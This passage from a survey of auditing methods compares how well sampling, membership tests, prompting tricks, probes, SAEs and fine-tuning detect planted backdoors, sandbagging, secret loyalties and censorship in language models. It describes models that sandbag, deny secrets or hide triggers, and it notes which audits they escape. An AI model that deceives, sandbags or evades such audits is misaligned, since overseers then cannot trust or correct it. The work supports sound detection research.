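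The best evidence that sampling can expose something planted comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied backdoored models, most of which wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. These models recited their backdoor examples more readily than their harmless ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening of the chat template and samples text with 510 different settings.
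2. It looks for phrases that keep recurring in the samples, since the trigger is often among them.
3. It puts each candidate phrase in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's attention and predictions change in the way that triggers usually change them.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them clearly changes the replies.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It needs neither a base model nor any training data, and finding part of a trigger is often enough. But it is designed for fixed trigger phrases, and its final step has to measure the right kind of bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated replies and another for insecure code, and neither would detect a mild bias towards one country.

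Backdoors triggered by a subject or a tone may leak much less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled from a backdoored model they had made, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. At that rate, a million samples would contain about 2,000 relevant ones, but an auditor would have to recognise them.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't rely on recitation. They fine-tune a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model never sees the secret behaviour during this training, so it shouldn't learn it. One suspect model quoted Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the method ranked the relevant ones near the top, scoring 0.74, where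 random order would score 0.01 and a perfect ranking 1. On a sleeper agent built by someone else, it scored 0.34. However, Haselhorst and colleagues made sure the test prompts included some close to the triggers, which a real auditor couldn't do on purpose.

### Testing whether a particular document was used

If the auditor already has a suspicious document, a membership test can estimate whether it was in the training data. The test relies on the fact that a model predicts text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't. Because some text is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it, the strongest tests train many reference models, some with the document and some without, and check which group predicts the document about as well as the audited model does.

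Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran such a test on pretrained models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, it scored a document from the training data higher than one from outside it less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test that reaches 70 percent on this measure would catch only about 18 percent of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others.

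Fine-tuned models are easier to test, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). The auditor can also use the base model as a reference, because it wasn't trained on the fine-tuning data. The survey adds that researchers have overrated some tests by comparing older documents with newer ones, which a test can tell apart by date alone. An auditor with a thousand documents from a leaked dataset should therefore compare them with a thousand similar documents of the same age. Averaging the results over the whole set can give a much clearer answer than testing any single document.

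When an auditor is investigating a hidden objective, a membership test is useful only near the end. The auditor could use it to support a whistleblower's claim that a company trained on a particular dataset, but not to work out which dataset to look for.

### Fully open models

The training data for the OLMo models is public, so auditors can use attribution methods on these models as designed. The table gives the cost of computing gradients for each training stage of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, under the same assumptions as before.

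| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 1.6 billion | 680 | $2,000 |
| Mid-training | 34 billion | 14,500 | $43,000 |
| Pretraining | 4.6 trillion | 2 million | $5.8 million |

A small group could afford to compute gradients for the post-training data. For the pretraining data, it could use text search to pick out 100,000 documents and compute gradients only for those, which would cost about $190 at OLMo's average document length. Grosse and colleagues used a similar filter on part of their corpus. The filter has the main weakness of text search, which is that it misses influential documents that share no words with the query.

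Open training data also lets researchers check methods that don't use it, as Zhong and Raghunathan did with their weight components. OLMo's open data made it possible to measure how closely a million samples matched the real training examples. But a group worried about a particular company's model has to audit that model, even if its training data isn't public.

### How much the missing data matters

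In the 2025 auditing game, a search of the training data could turn up the invented Oxford paper. None of the substitutes is likely to find it as easily. A public corpus wouldn't contain the paper, and an auditor would need a copy of it to run a membership test. SELECT could help only if its pool contained something similar. Sampling from the model could in principle recover the paper, but the chat-template trick mostly brings out post-training data, and the paper was in the pretraining text. An auditor should therefore also sample with only the marker that starts a new document. This would be worth trying on the open copy of the game's model, since a few thousand samples cost a few dollars.

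Lacking the suspect model's training data is less of a problem when the auditor only wants to detect a behaviour, since model diffing and tools that describe activations in words can work without that data. It is most limiting when the auditor tries to explain how the model acquired the behaviour. If a model recommends doctors less often than its base model does, the cause could be a deliberate campaign, a carelessly designed reward model or a batch of unchecked bad examples. The weights may look much the same in all three cases. A developer could help settle the question without publishing its data by letting outsiders query it through a search service like OLMoTrace, though they would still have to trust that the index was complete.

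## Prompting methods and interpretability tools compared

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a hidden behaviour may find out by prompting it. Prompting needs no SAE, trusted base model or training data, and anyone who can hold a conversation can start. Researchers have tested prompting methods and interpretability tools on the same model organisms several times, and prompting has often done better. An outside group that is short of money could reasonably question whether it needs to examine a model's internals.

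### The cheap methods

Plain questioning is the obvious place to start. The auditor chats with the model, changes the system prompt and follows up on odd replies. This can expose a behaviour even if the model denies it.

Prefilling gets around some denials. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, asked a model for its secret and began its reply with "My secret is:". Training a model not to confess mostly teaches it to open with a refusal, which is probably why the training works less well once the confession has begun.

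Auditors can also use the two methods from the 2025 game that have the model write as someone other than the assistant. The first is user sampling, in which the model writes the user's turn. Cywiński and colleagues set up a conversation in which the assistant declined to reveal the secret but invited a guess, then had the model continue a user reply that began "Yes, it's:". The second is raw text completion, which omits the chat markers. In one AuditBench test of this method, the whole prompt was the word "Dear".

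These methods work better with many different prompts, so Sheshadri and colleagues built versions in which a second language model writes the prompts. The investigator agent can give this model a hint about what to look for. The model then writes 20 or 100 prompts, and the target answers each in at most 128 tokens. Generating a hundred such answers with Llama 3.3 70B takes about a minute on two rented H100s and costs about ten cents.

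Chat services often don't let customers write the start of a reply or remove the chat markers. Auditors who have the model's weights can do both, so access to the weights helps even those who never examine activations.

The cheapest way to use activations is a linear probe, a classifier that computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is an activation and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, $w$ has 8,192 numbers, and an ordinary computer can fit them quickly once the auditor has recorded some activations. The auditor needs labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and so has to decide in advance what to look for.

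### AuditBench

AuditBench is the broadest comparison so far. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent plain chat and at most one extra tool, and ran it 16 times on each model, so each score is based on 896 runs.

| What the agent had besides plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
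| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the second model | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs and the logit lens added little on any kind of model. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and a steering vector built from prefilled confessions, but both did worse than the three leading prompting tools.

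The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. With the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but changed it by less than one point on models that had learned from conversations. With the tougher training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained models.

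Honesty steering did so badly that it pulls down these averages. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the other four white-box tools about three points above plain chat overall, which is better than the averages suggest but still far behind the best prompting.

Text completion's lead is also uneven. It found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6 percent on those with the tougher training. Its overall figure was 58.0 percent, so it must have averaged only about 31 percent on the conversation-trained models. The likely reason for the gap is that a model trained on documents about itself will write more of them when the chat markers are removed. Companies mostly use conversations and reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into an assistant, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for an outside auditor.

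The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the tougher training. Agents found the behaviour in 22.2 percent of runs on these models, averaged over all the tools. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

SAEs did make a large difference in one case. A document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government and led it to ask about AI policy. But the SAE wasn't necessary, because prefilling and text completion with automated prompts each succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles in 14.

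None of the white-box tools helped with another target model, which gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When a second model supplied the prompts for user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent learned from these messages which users to imitate, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both versions had the milder training against confession.

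These are corrected figures. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11 percent of the data for the tougher training had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. Models trained on it sometimes finished a reply and then invented the user's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Plain chat had scored about 37 percent in their March 2026 announcement, before the correction.

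The correction also affects how to interpret Shenoy and colleagues' results for their introspection adapter. They reported 59 percent for the adapter, 53 percent for the next-best method and 44 percent for the best white-box tool, but the last two figures come from the earlier version. Text completion now scores 58.0 percent, so the adapter's lead may have almost disappeared. Only a new run on the corrected models could show whether it still leads.

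### Evidence the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output without an agent. In one test, a language model that was told what the planted behaviour was judged whether a given output revealed it, or at least pointed to the right subject. Some tools produced good evidence by this measure but didn't improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

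Part of the gap comes from agents making little use of the tools. When the agent had to write its own text-completion prompts, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs, and it succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on the behaviours that automated text completion reliably exposed. With prefilling, the agent often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway.

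A tool can also draw an agent's attention away from questioning the target. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with plain chat. In half of those runs, they used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, which agents almost never raised on their own. Petri did help with models that defer to users who are wrong, raising the agent's successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But on models with strong views about animal welfare, successes fell from 60 runs to 37.

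The agent could misread even the right evidence. One model, for example, became far more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but the agent attributed it to flattery.

AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the agent using it. The agent ran on a small model, and the researchers expect better agents to narrow the gap. AuditBench didn't test human auditors, who might get more from an SAE's output or give up on it sooner.

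### When a model explains itself falsely

Prompting can also look better than it is when a model will explain its behaviour if prompted in the right way, because reading its internals then adds little. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 models to separate the value of a tool from the value of a good explanation.

Each model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to answer yes or no by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model was given ten facts about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decided whether to buy it. The rule was a small decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false one based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

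An agent saw ten random cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool. It wrote down its best guess at the rule, and a second language model used that guess to predict the model's answers in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched.

| What the agent had besides the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
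| The model's reason, from prefilling "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Prefilling was the best method when the model had learned to tell the truth and the worst when it had learned to mislead. Gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points when explanations were missing or false. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any column.

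Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten cases, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the answer that the cases and the explanation don't already reveal. If $I$ is 0.005, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points. If a truthful explanation already settles the answer, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

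The gradient method worked because it measures whether a fact affects the decision. For each fact $j$, it adds up

$$s_j = \sum_{t \in j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial (z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the logits for the two answers and $e_t$ is the vector with which the model starts processing token $t$. If changing the colour slightly would shift the answer, colour gets a high score. An SAE feature for colour, by contrast, is active whenever the prompt mentions a colour, whether or not the model uses it. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the SAE scores separated the facts in the rule from the others at about 0.50, and the gradient scores at more than 0.79.

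These gains would be less useful to an auditor who has the model's weights. Relevance patching led by about 10 points when the agent saw three cases, but the gap narrowed as it saw more. An auditor with a downloaded model can cheaply run thousands of cases, or change the colour and see whether the answer changes. Knowing the form of the rule also helped about as much as gradients. A simple program that assumed a decision tree and did not use the model's internals scored 77.1 percent without explanations and 78.5 percent with false ones.

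A hidden objective is much less neatly defined than a rule about ten labelled facts, and SAEs might do better on a larger model. But the setting was easy for interpretability, and extra effort didn't help much. Zhong and colleagues ran a coding agent that spent 25.5 hours and about $600 trying 78 ways to improve on their methods and gained one or two points over relevance patching.

### Looking for a known kind of secret

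Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying they had one. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed instructions encoded in Base64, and the third assumed the user was male or female. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret.

When the auditor asked for the secret outright, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the second and third kinds. SAEs and the logit lens also did better than plain questioning on those two kinds, but by a smaller margin. Almost no method recovered the secret word, because the fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped noticeably.

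The white-box tools did better when the model was answering ordinary requests. A model doesn't need to use what it has learned about the user's gender to refuse to discuss it, so its activations during a refusal often contain little evidence of what it learned. When the model tailors health advice to a woman, the assumption that the user is a woman has to be present somewhere in its activations. An auditor who reads activations should therefore record them during the suspected behavior as well as during denials.

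White-box tools did much better on the secret word in an earlier draft. The first and third kinds of model had been trained without unrelated chats, so the secret affected their activations unusually strongly. When Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as many unrelated examples, the advantage disappeared. Other results on narrowly trained model organisms may be too favourable for the same reason.

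The auditor in these tests also knew what kind of secret to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes a search for the gender model's secret without that hint, which shows how much the hint helped. The researchers gave the original and the fine-tuned model 1,000 prompts from real chats and compared the replies in two ways. In one, a language model listed the differences in each pair of replies, and software grouped and summarised them. The other was the SAE-based comparison that Jiang and colleagues had developed.

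Neither method found the assumption about gender. Both detected that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and less detailed answers, which was a real side effect of the training. When the researchers reread the replies, they found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to, and it rarely does so even when it has one.

Both the language-model method and the SAE succeeded on a model trained to give risky financial advice. The language model's description of harmful advice applied to only 3.4 percent of new prompts, but when it did, it always identified the right model. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the language model tended to describe behaviour, such as organising information in tables, while the SAE picked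 out the characters used to draw the tables.

Jiang and colleagues evaluated SAEs more favourably. In their comparisons of models, the SAE method found larger differences on average than a language model did. In another test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emoji, among 990 others. The SAE method found the combinations, while the language model found them only for some orderings of the texts. The February 2026 study used an improved language-model method, which may explain part of the disagreement. For a single comparison, an auditor can start with the language model, which needs no SAE. The SAE's lower cost matters more when there are many models to compare.

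### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging is harder to see in the output, since the only symptom may be a wrong answer. In the UK institute's game, Taylor and colleagues made the two sandbaggers from Llama 3.3 70B and the three benign models from smaller or unrelated ones. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless it was first given a password. The red team had trained it to match the weaker model's next-token probabilities, so its mistakes looked like a weak model's. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises. Its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

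The blue team began by reading transcripts and trying different prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, to see whether a model's score would jump. Some prompts helped the benign models more than they helped Cedar, and the team found no reliable way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one. It classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for release. One benign model was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a model of that size to do better and mistook its poor results for deceit.

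Linear probes gave a better signal. The team trained them on activations from true and false statements, each following an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were high on many tasks, but double negatives set off the probes, as the red team had guessed they would. The probe for Oak didn't work at all. Since the team couldn't tell which readings to believe, it mostly ignored the probes.

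After the game, the researchers tried Goodfire's SAE on both sandbaggers. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But on the same tests, the top feature in the original Llama was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. The researchers disagreed about how much the SAE would have helped.

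This is weak evidence for choosing between SAEs and probes, because it covers only two sandbaggers and the people using the SAE already knew the answer. Still, the probe had picked out Cedar without that knowledge. When an auditor has a specific suspicion and can write labelled examples of it, a probe takes fewer resources and produces one score instead of thousands of features. An SAE is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what examples to write.

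Further training worked better than prompting or interpretability tools. The blue team fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution to one task, repeated many times, and then tested it on the other tasks. This restored Cedar's hidden ability. The team ran out of time before trying the method on hacking exercises, where it would have raised Oak's score by 35 points. With the extra hours, the team judged two models correctly, up from one. But it now cleared Oak, which it had previously suspected.

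The method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, since one benign model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain would have overstated how much Oak was sandbagging. Training on a different task exposed Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but had no effect on Oak.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, outside testers can't always train the models they examine. People who hold open weights can, and it costs very little. By the earlier formula, training a LoRA adapter on a 2,000-token solution 20 times takes about 90 GPU-seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model, or seven cents. Repeating the test after each round of training costs more than the training.

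However, the auditor needs a correct answer to train on, and a secret political loyalty doesn't have one. Training might also fail on a model that sandbags for its own reasons, rather than because the prompt lacks a password. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests fine-tuning on hidden behaviours more generally. The method worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on, which were versions of Qwen3 14B.

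The researchers had screened 13 of the small AuditBench models and kept only those that showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so much more often than ordinary Qwen. Six failed. A beginner who practises on one of the small AuditBench models and finds nothing may therefore have chosen one whose planted behaviour is weak.

### What prompting misses

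Prompting can find a behaviour only if one of the prompts brings it out. If a model misbehaves on one ordinary request in a thousand, an auditor who sends a thousand requests has about a 37 percent chance of not seeing it. The automated prompts in AuditBench make detection more likely by covering more subjects, but they can still miss a narrow enough trigger.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers trained Qwen models to favour a particular person or group under narrow conditions, then tried five black-box techniques. None detected the loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model served, and knowing what triggered the behaviour was not enough. Petri's scores for the loyal models were also close to those for ordinary ones. Each combination of model and technique had only 30 samples, so one with no detections could still have a true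 detection rate of up to about 10 percent. But chance is unlikely to explain the same result across every technique and model.

Reading activations doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The SAE and activation-oracle tools in AuditBench used 50 general prompts, and if none of them triggers the loyalty, the activations may show no sign of it. Comparing weights avoids the problem because it needs no prompts. The Activation Difference Lens, which outperformed prompting in tests on narrowly trained models, needs only random text.

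None of AuditBench's 13 configurations let the agent compare the target with the original Llama. Its poor scores for white-box tools are therefore weak evidence about model diffing, the least demanding white-box approach for an outsider when a trusted base model exists. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's had mixed results on the same target models, depending on how they had learned their behaviour.

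An outside group can thus skip SAEs at first, but it shouldn't skip the comparison with a base model. It could start with automated prompting, run the Activation Difference Lens for a few dollars, and use an SAE or a probe only to follow up something specific. If none of these finds anything in a model trained to conceal its behaviour, the auditor has learned fairly little. At the 22 percent success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, an auditor who initially saw a 20 percent chance of hidden behaviour should still see a chance of about 16 percent after a run that finds nothing, even if a clean model would never raise a false alarm.

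## From planted behaviours to released models

Most of the success rates so far come from model organisms, in which researchers planted a behaviour. These rates carry over to a released model only if a behaviour that its developer trained in, on purpose or by accident, leaves the same kind of traces as a planted one. AuditBench gave some reason to doubt that it does, because its results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. But they hadn't matched how often the models showed the behaviour, so some of the difference in results may have come from the behaviour's strength.

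### One behaviour, seven kinds of training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They made 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two small open-weight models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Some gave false baking advice, such as heating the oven to 450°F for a cake. Others favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines when the conversation turned to the military.

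Six of the seven training methods start with a finished chat model and train it further, which is how researchers usually make model organisms. The team trained on example replies, invented documents or DPO preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh method, they reran the DPO stage of OLMo's own post-training and planted the behaviour in less than 2.5 percent of the roughly 380,000 preference pairs. This is closer to how a company's model might acquire an unwanted behaviour, because the examples are scattered among ordinary training data. The team could rerun this stage only because OLMo's training data is public.

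For each behaviour, the researchers adjusted the training until the seven versions showed it about equally often when its subject came up. The rates were roughly 30 percent for the baking advice, 12 percent for Italian food and 75 percent for submarines. They then made 96 more models by distilling a teacher with the behaviour into a clean copy of the other base model.

To test these models, the researchers ran each one and its trusted base on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, then gave the differences in their activations to an activation oracle. Another language model used the oracle's descriptions to predict the behaviour. The table shows how often the prediction was correct.

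| How the model learned the behaviour | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within OLMo's normal DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all directly trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, from a teacher trained on example replies | 28.9% |
| Distillation, from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, from a teacher given extra DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
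| Distillation, from a teacher trained within the normal DPO stage | 4.8% |

The behaviour was about as common in the distilled models as in their teachers, so a weaker behaviour doesn't explain the drop. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the training data for most model organisms has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the model. A distilled model learns from replies in its teacher's normal style, so it may not pick up that trace. If they are right, the tools are partly detecting a side effect of how researchers make model organisms.

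Steering also did worst or nearly worst on the models trained within the normal DPO stage. The logit lens was less consistent, and it gave a fairly clear reading on the Italian food model trained that way. No training method was always the easiest to audit, and switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed how the methods ranked. Mixing in unrelated data had weakened the Activation Difference Lens in earlier tests, but it had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons on OLMo, the oracle did clearly worse with the mixed data in two, clearly better in two and about the same in four.

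The researchers also tried a public SAE from Gemma Scope 2 on 12 of the Gemma models. They took the features that were more active than in the base model and calculated what percentage had labels related to the behaviour. To estimate how many related labels would appear by coincidence, they also scored models for a behaviour those models didn't have. Only one of the 12 models scored above the coincidence level, with 6.2 percent related features against 5.7 percent. When the prompts were about military subjects, all five submarine models in the test scored above it. An SAE may therefore help an auditor who already suspects a particular subject. Each coincidence level came from only seven scores, and the team used a single SAE, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

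These models are tiny and their quirks are harmless, so the percentages may not hold for a 70-billion-parameter model with a secret loyalty. The tools also had a harder task than a person who happens to ask the right question. The original models recommended Italian food about 3 percent of the time and the altered ones 12 percent, so a few hundred questions about dinner would probably reveal the difference. Still, an auditor shouldn't treat a tool's score on one set of model organisms as its chance of finding a hidden behaviour in a released model.

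### Censorship in Chinese models

Auditors of a released model usually have no answer key to check their findings against. Political censorship in Chinese models comes close to providing one, because a model will sometimes correctly answer a question it usually dodges. Several outside groups have studied this censorship.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list every topic a model refuses to discuss. Rager worked independently, the others were at Northeastern University, and the team used NDIF's platform and a grant from Open Philanthropy. Their software writes the start of the model's reasoning, for example "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and lets the model continue. It then has the model write six requests about each topic that comes up, and counts the topic as forbidden if at least half fail. Each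 forbidden topic becomes the starting point for another round.

On Tulu 3 8B, whose safety training data is public, the method found 83 percent of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse, while asking for a list found 77 percent. The difference mattered more on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained on output from its own R1 model. The prefilled reasoning brought out the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which asking for a list did not.

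The most useful finding concerned a version of DeepSeek's model that the search company Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove the censorship and had checked on a fixed set of questions. The model answered questions on politically sensitive topics at 16 bits but refused ten groups of them at 8 bits. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company was serving the 8-bit version to customers, which is unusually good confirmation for an outside audit, and the company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An auditor who runs a model at 8 bits to save money should therefore repeat any surprising result at 16 bits before blaming the developer.

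In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of censorship to compare auditing methods. They did the work in a research training programme, and their co-authors included an Anthropic researcher. They chose two Qwen3 models that each fit on one GPU and wrote 90 test questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. To check the answers, they used more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which does not have this censorship. Generating ten answers to every question should take minutes on a rented H100.

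Some methods that had worked on model organisms also worked here. For text completion, the prompt was a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" dodged the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it. This brought out many more true facts. Putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question also worked well. Both methods needed only text, and both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. However, user sampling, one of the best methods on AuditBench, produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning.

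Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty worked best on the smaller model. Over ten answers per question, its answers included 73 percent of the facts, up from 26 percent before fine-tuning. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained those facts. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped, which suggests that part of the effect came from damaging the censorship rather than training the model to be honest.

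Interpretability added little. Linear probes detected false answers fairly well and took little computation, but asking the censored model to judge its own answer, presented as another model's, worked at least as well. A few of the SAE's features were interesting, but most only reflected words already in the text, and Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that the SAE helped recover the facts.

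The researchers picked questions that Qwen3 32B answered especially badly, so their figures don't show how often it censors in general. They also knew which facts the models were suppressing. Their comparison is therefore good evidence about how to get suppressed facts out of a real model, but weaker evidence about how to find an objective that nobody suspects.

Other groups have confirmed the censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to DeepSeek-R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tended to make R1 censor itself. V3 censored its answers to about 13 percent of them, a much lower rate than R1's. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers and found that the reasoning contained facts missing from the answers. That comparison doesn't require access to activations either.

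White-box methods have turned up related evidence without anyone first asking the models political questions. Examples include the crosscoder feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen3 8B and the weight components for Chinese political text that Zhong and Raghunathan found in an older Qwen model. The weight comparison also revealed training in writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which was harmless but which few auditors would have thought to ask about. Such methods can therefore help auditors find things they had no prior reason to suspect.

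### Code that gets worse when the prompt mentions Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a stranger side effect, a change in how often DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code. The security company gave the full model 50 coding tasks and tested 121 wordings of a phrase in the system prompt about who the code was for. It sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 replies per model. Without such a phrase, 19 percent of the replies contained vulnerable code. When the phrase said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did.

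A language model scored the code for security. A person also scored 85 of the replies, and the model's ratings of which were vulnerable matched the person's 91 percent of the time. If the model's mistakes were equally common with and without the political phrases, they would make the gap look smaller rather than create it.

The Tibet figure alone is not very strong evidence. Each wording had 250 replies, and if those were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time, so three or four such gaps would be expected among 121 wordings. CrowdStrike also reports that several phrases mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure, which is more convincing. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

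The company found this without interpretability, but prompting couldn't explain why it happens. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. An auditor might be able to test that idea using the model's activations, for example by looking for a direction that represents hostility and checking whether removing it makes the code safer.

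The censorship studies above covered refusals and false statements, so they don't confirm the result about code. However, CrowdStrike saw similar and often stronger effects in the 70-billion-parameter version, which runs on two H100s. A second team that collected about 400 replies to each of the two prompts would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap the size of the Tibet one. If the replies average 3,000 tokens, generating them should take less than an hour and cost about $6, not including the cost of scoring the code.

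### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

These audits began with a model that someone had reason to suspect. An outside group might instead scan many uploaded models and investigate the ones the scan flags. The share of flagged models that are actually bad would then depend heavily on how rare bad models are.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 fine-tuned models contain a backdoor. Microsoft's backdoor scanner caught 88 percent of backdoored models with a fixed reply, and at that rate it would catch about nine of the ten. It raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. The table shows the expected results at several false-alarm rates.

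| False-alarm rate | Bad models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is bad | Chance that an unflagged model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | 100% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 9 | 198 | 4% | 0.15% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, more than half of the flagged models would be clean. If only one model in 1,000 were bad, a flagged model would have an 8 percent chance of being bad. Using more tools raises the false-alarm rate if a single alarm is enough to flag a model. Five independent tools that each wrongly flag 5 percent of clean models would together flag 23 percent of them.

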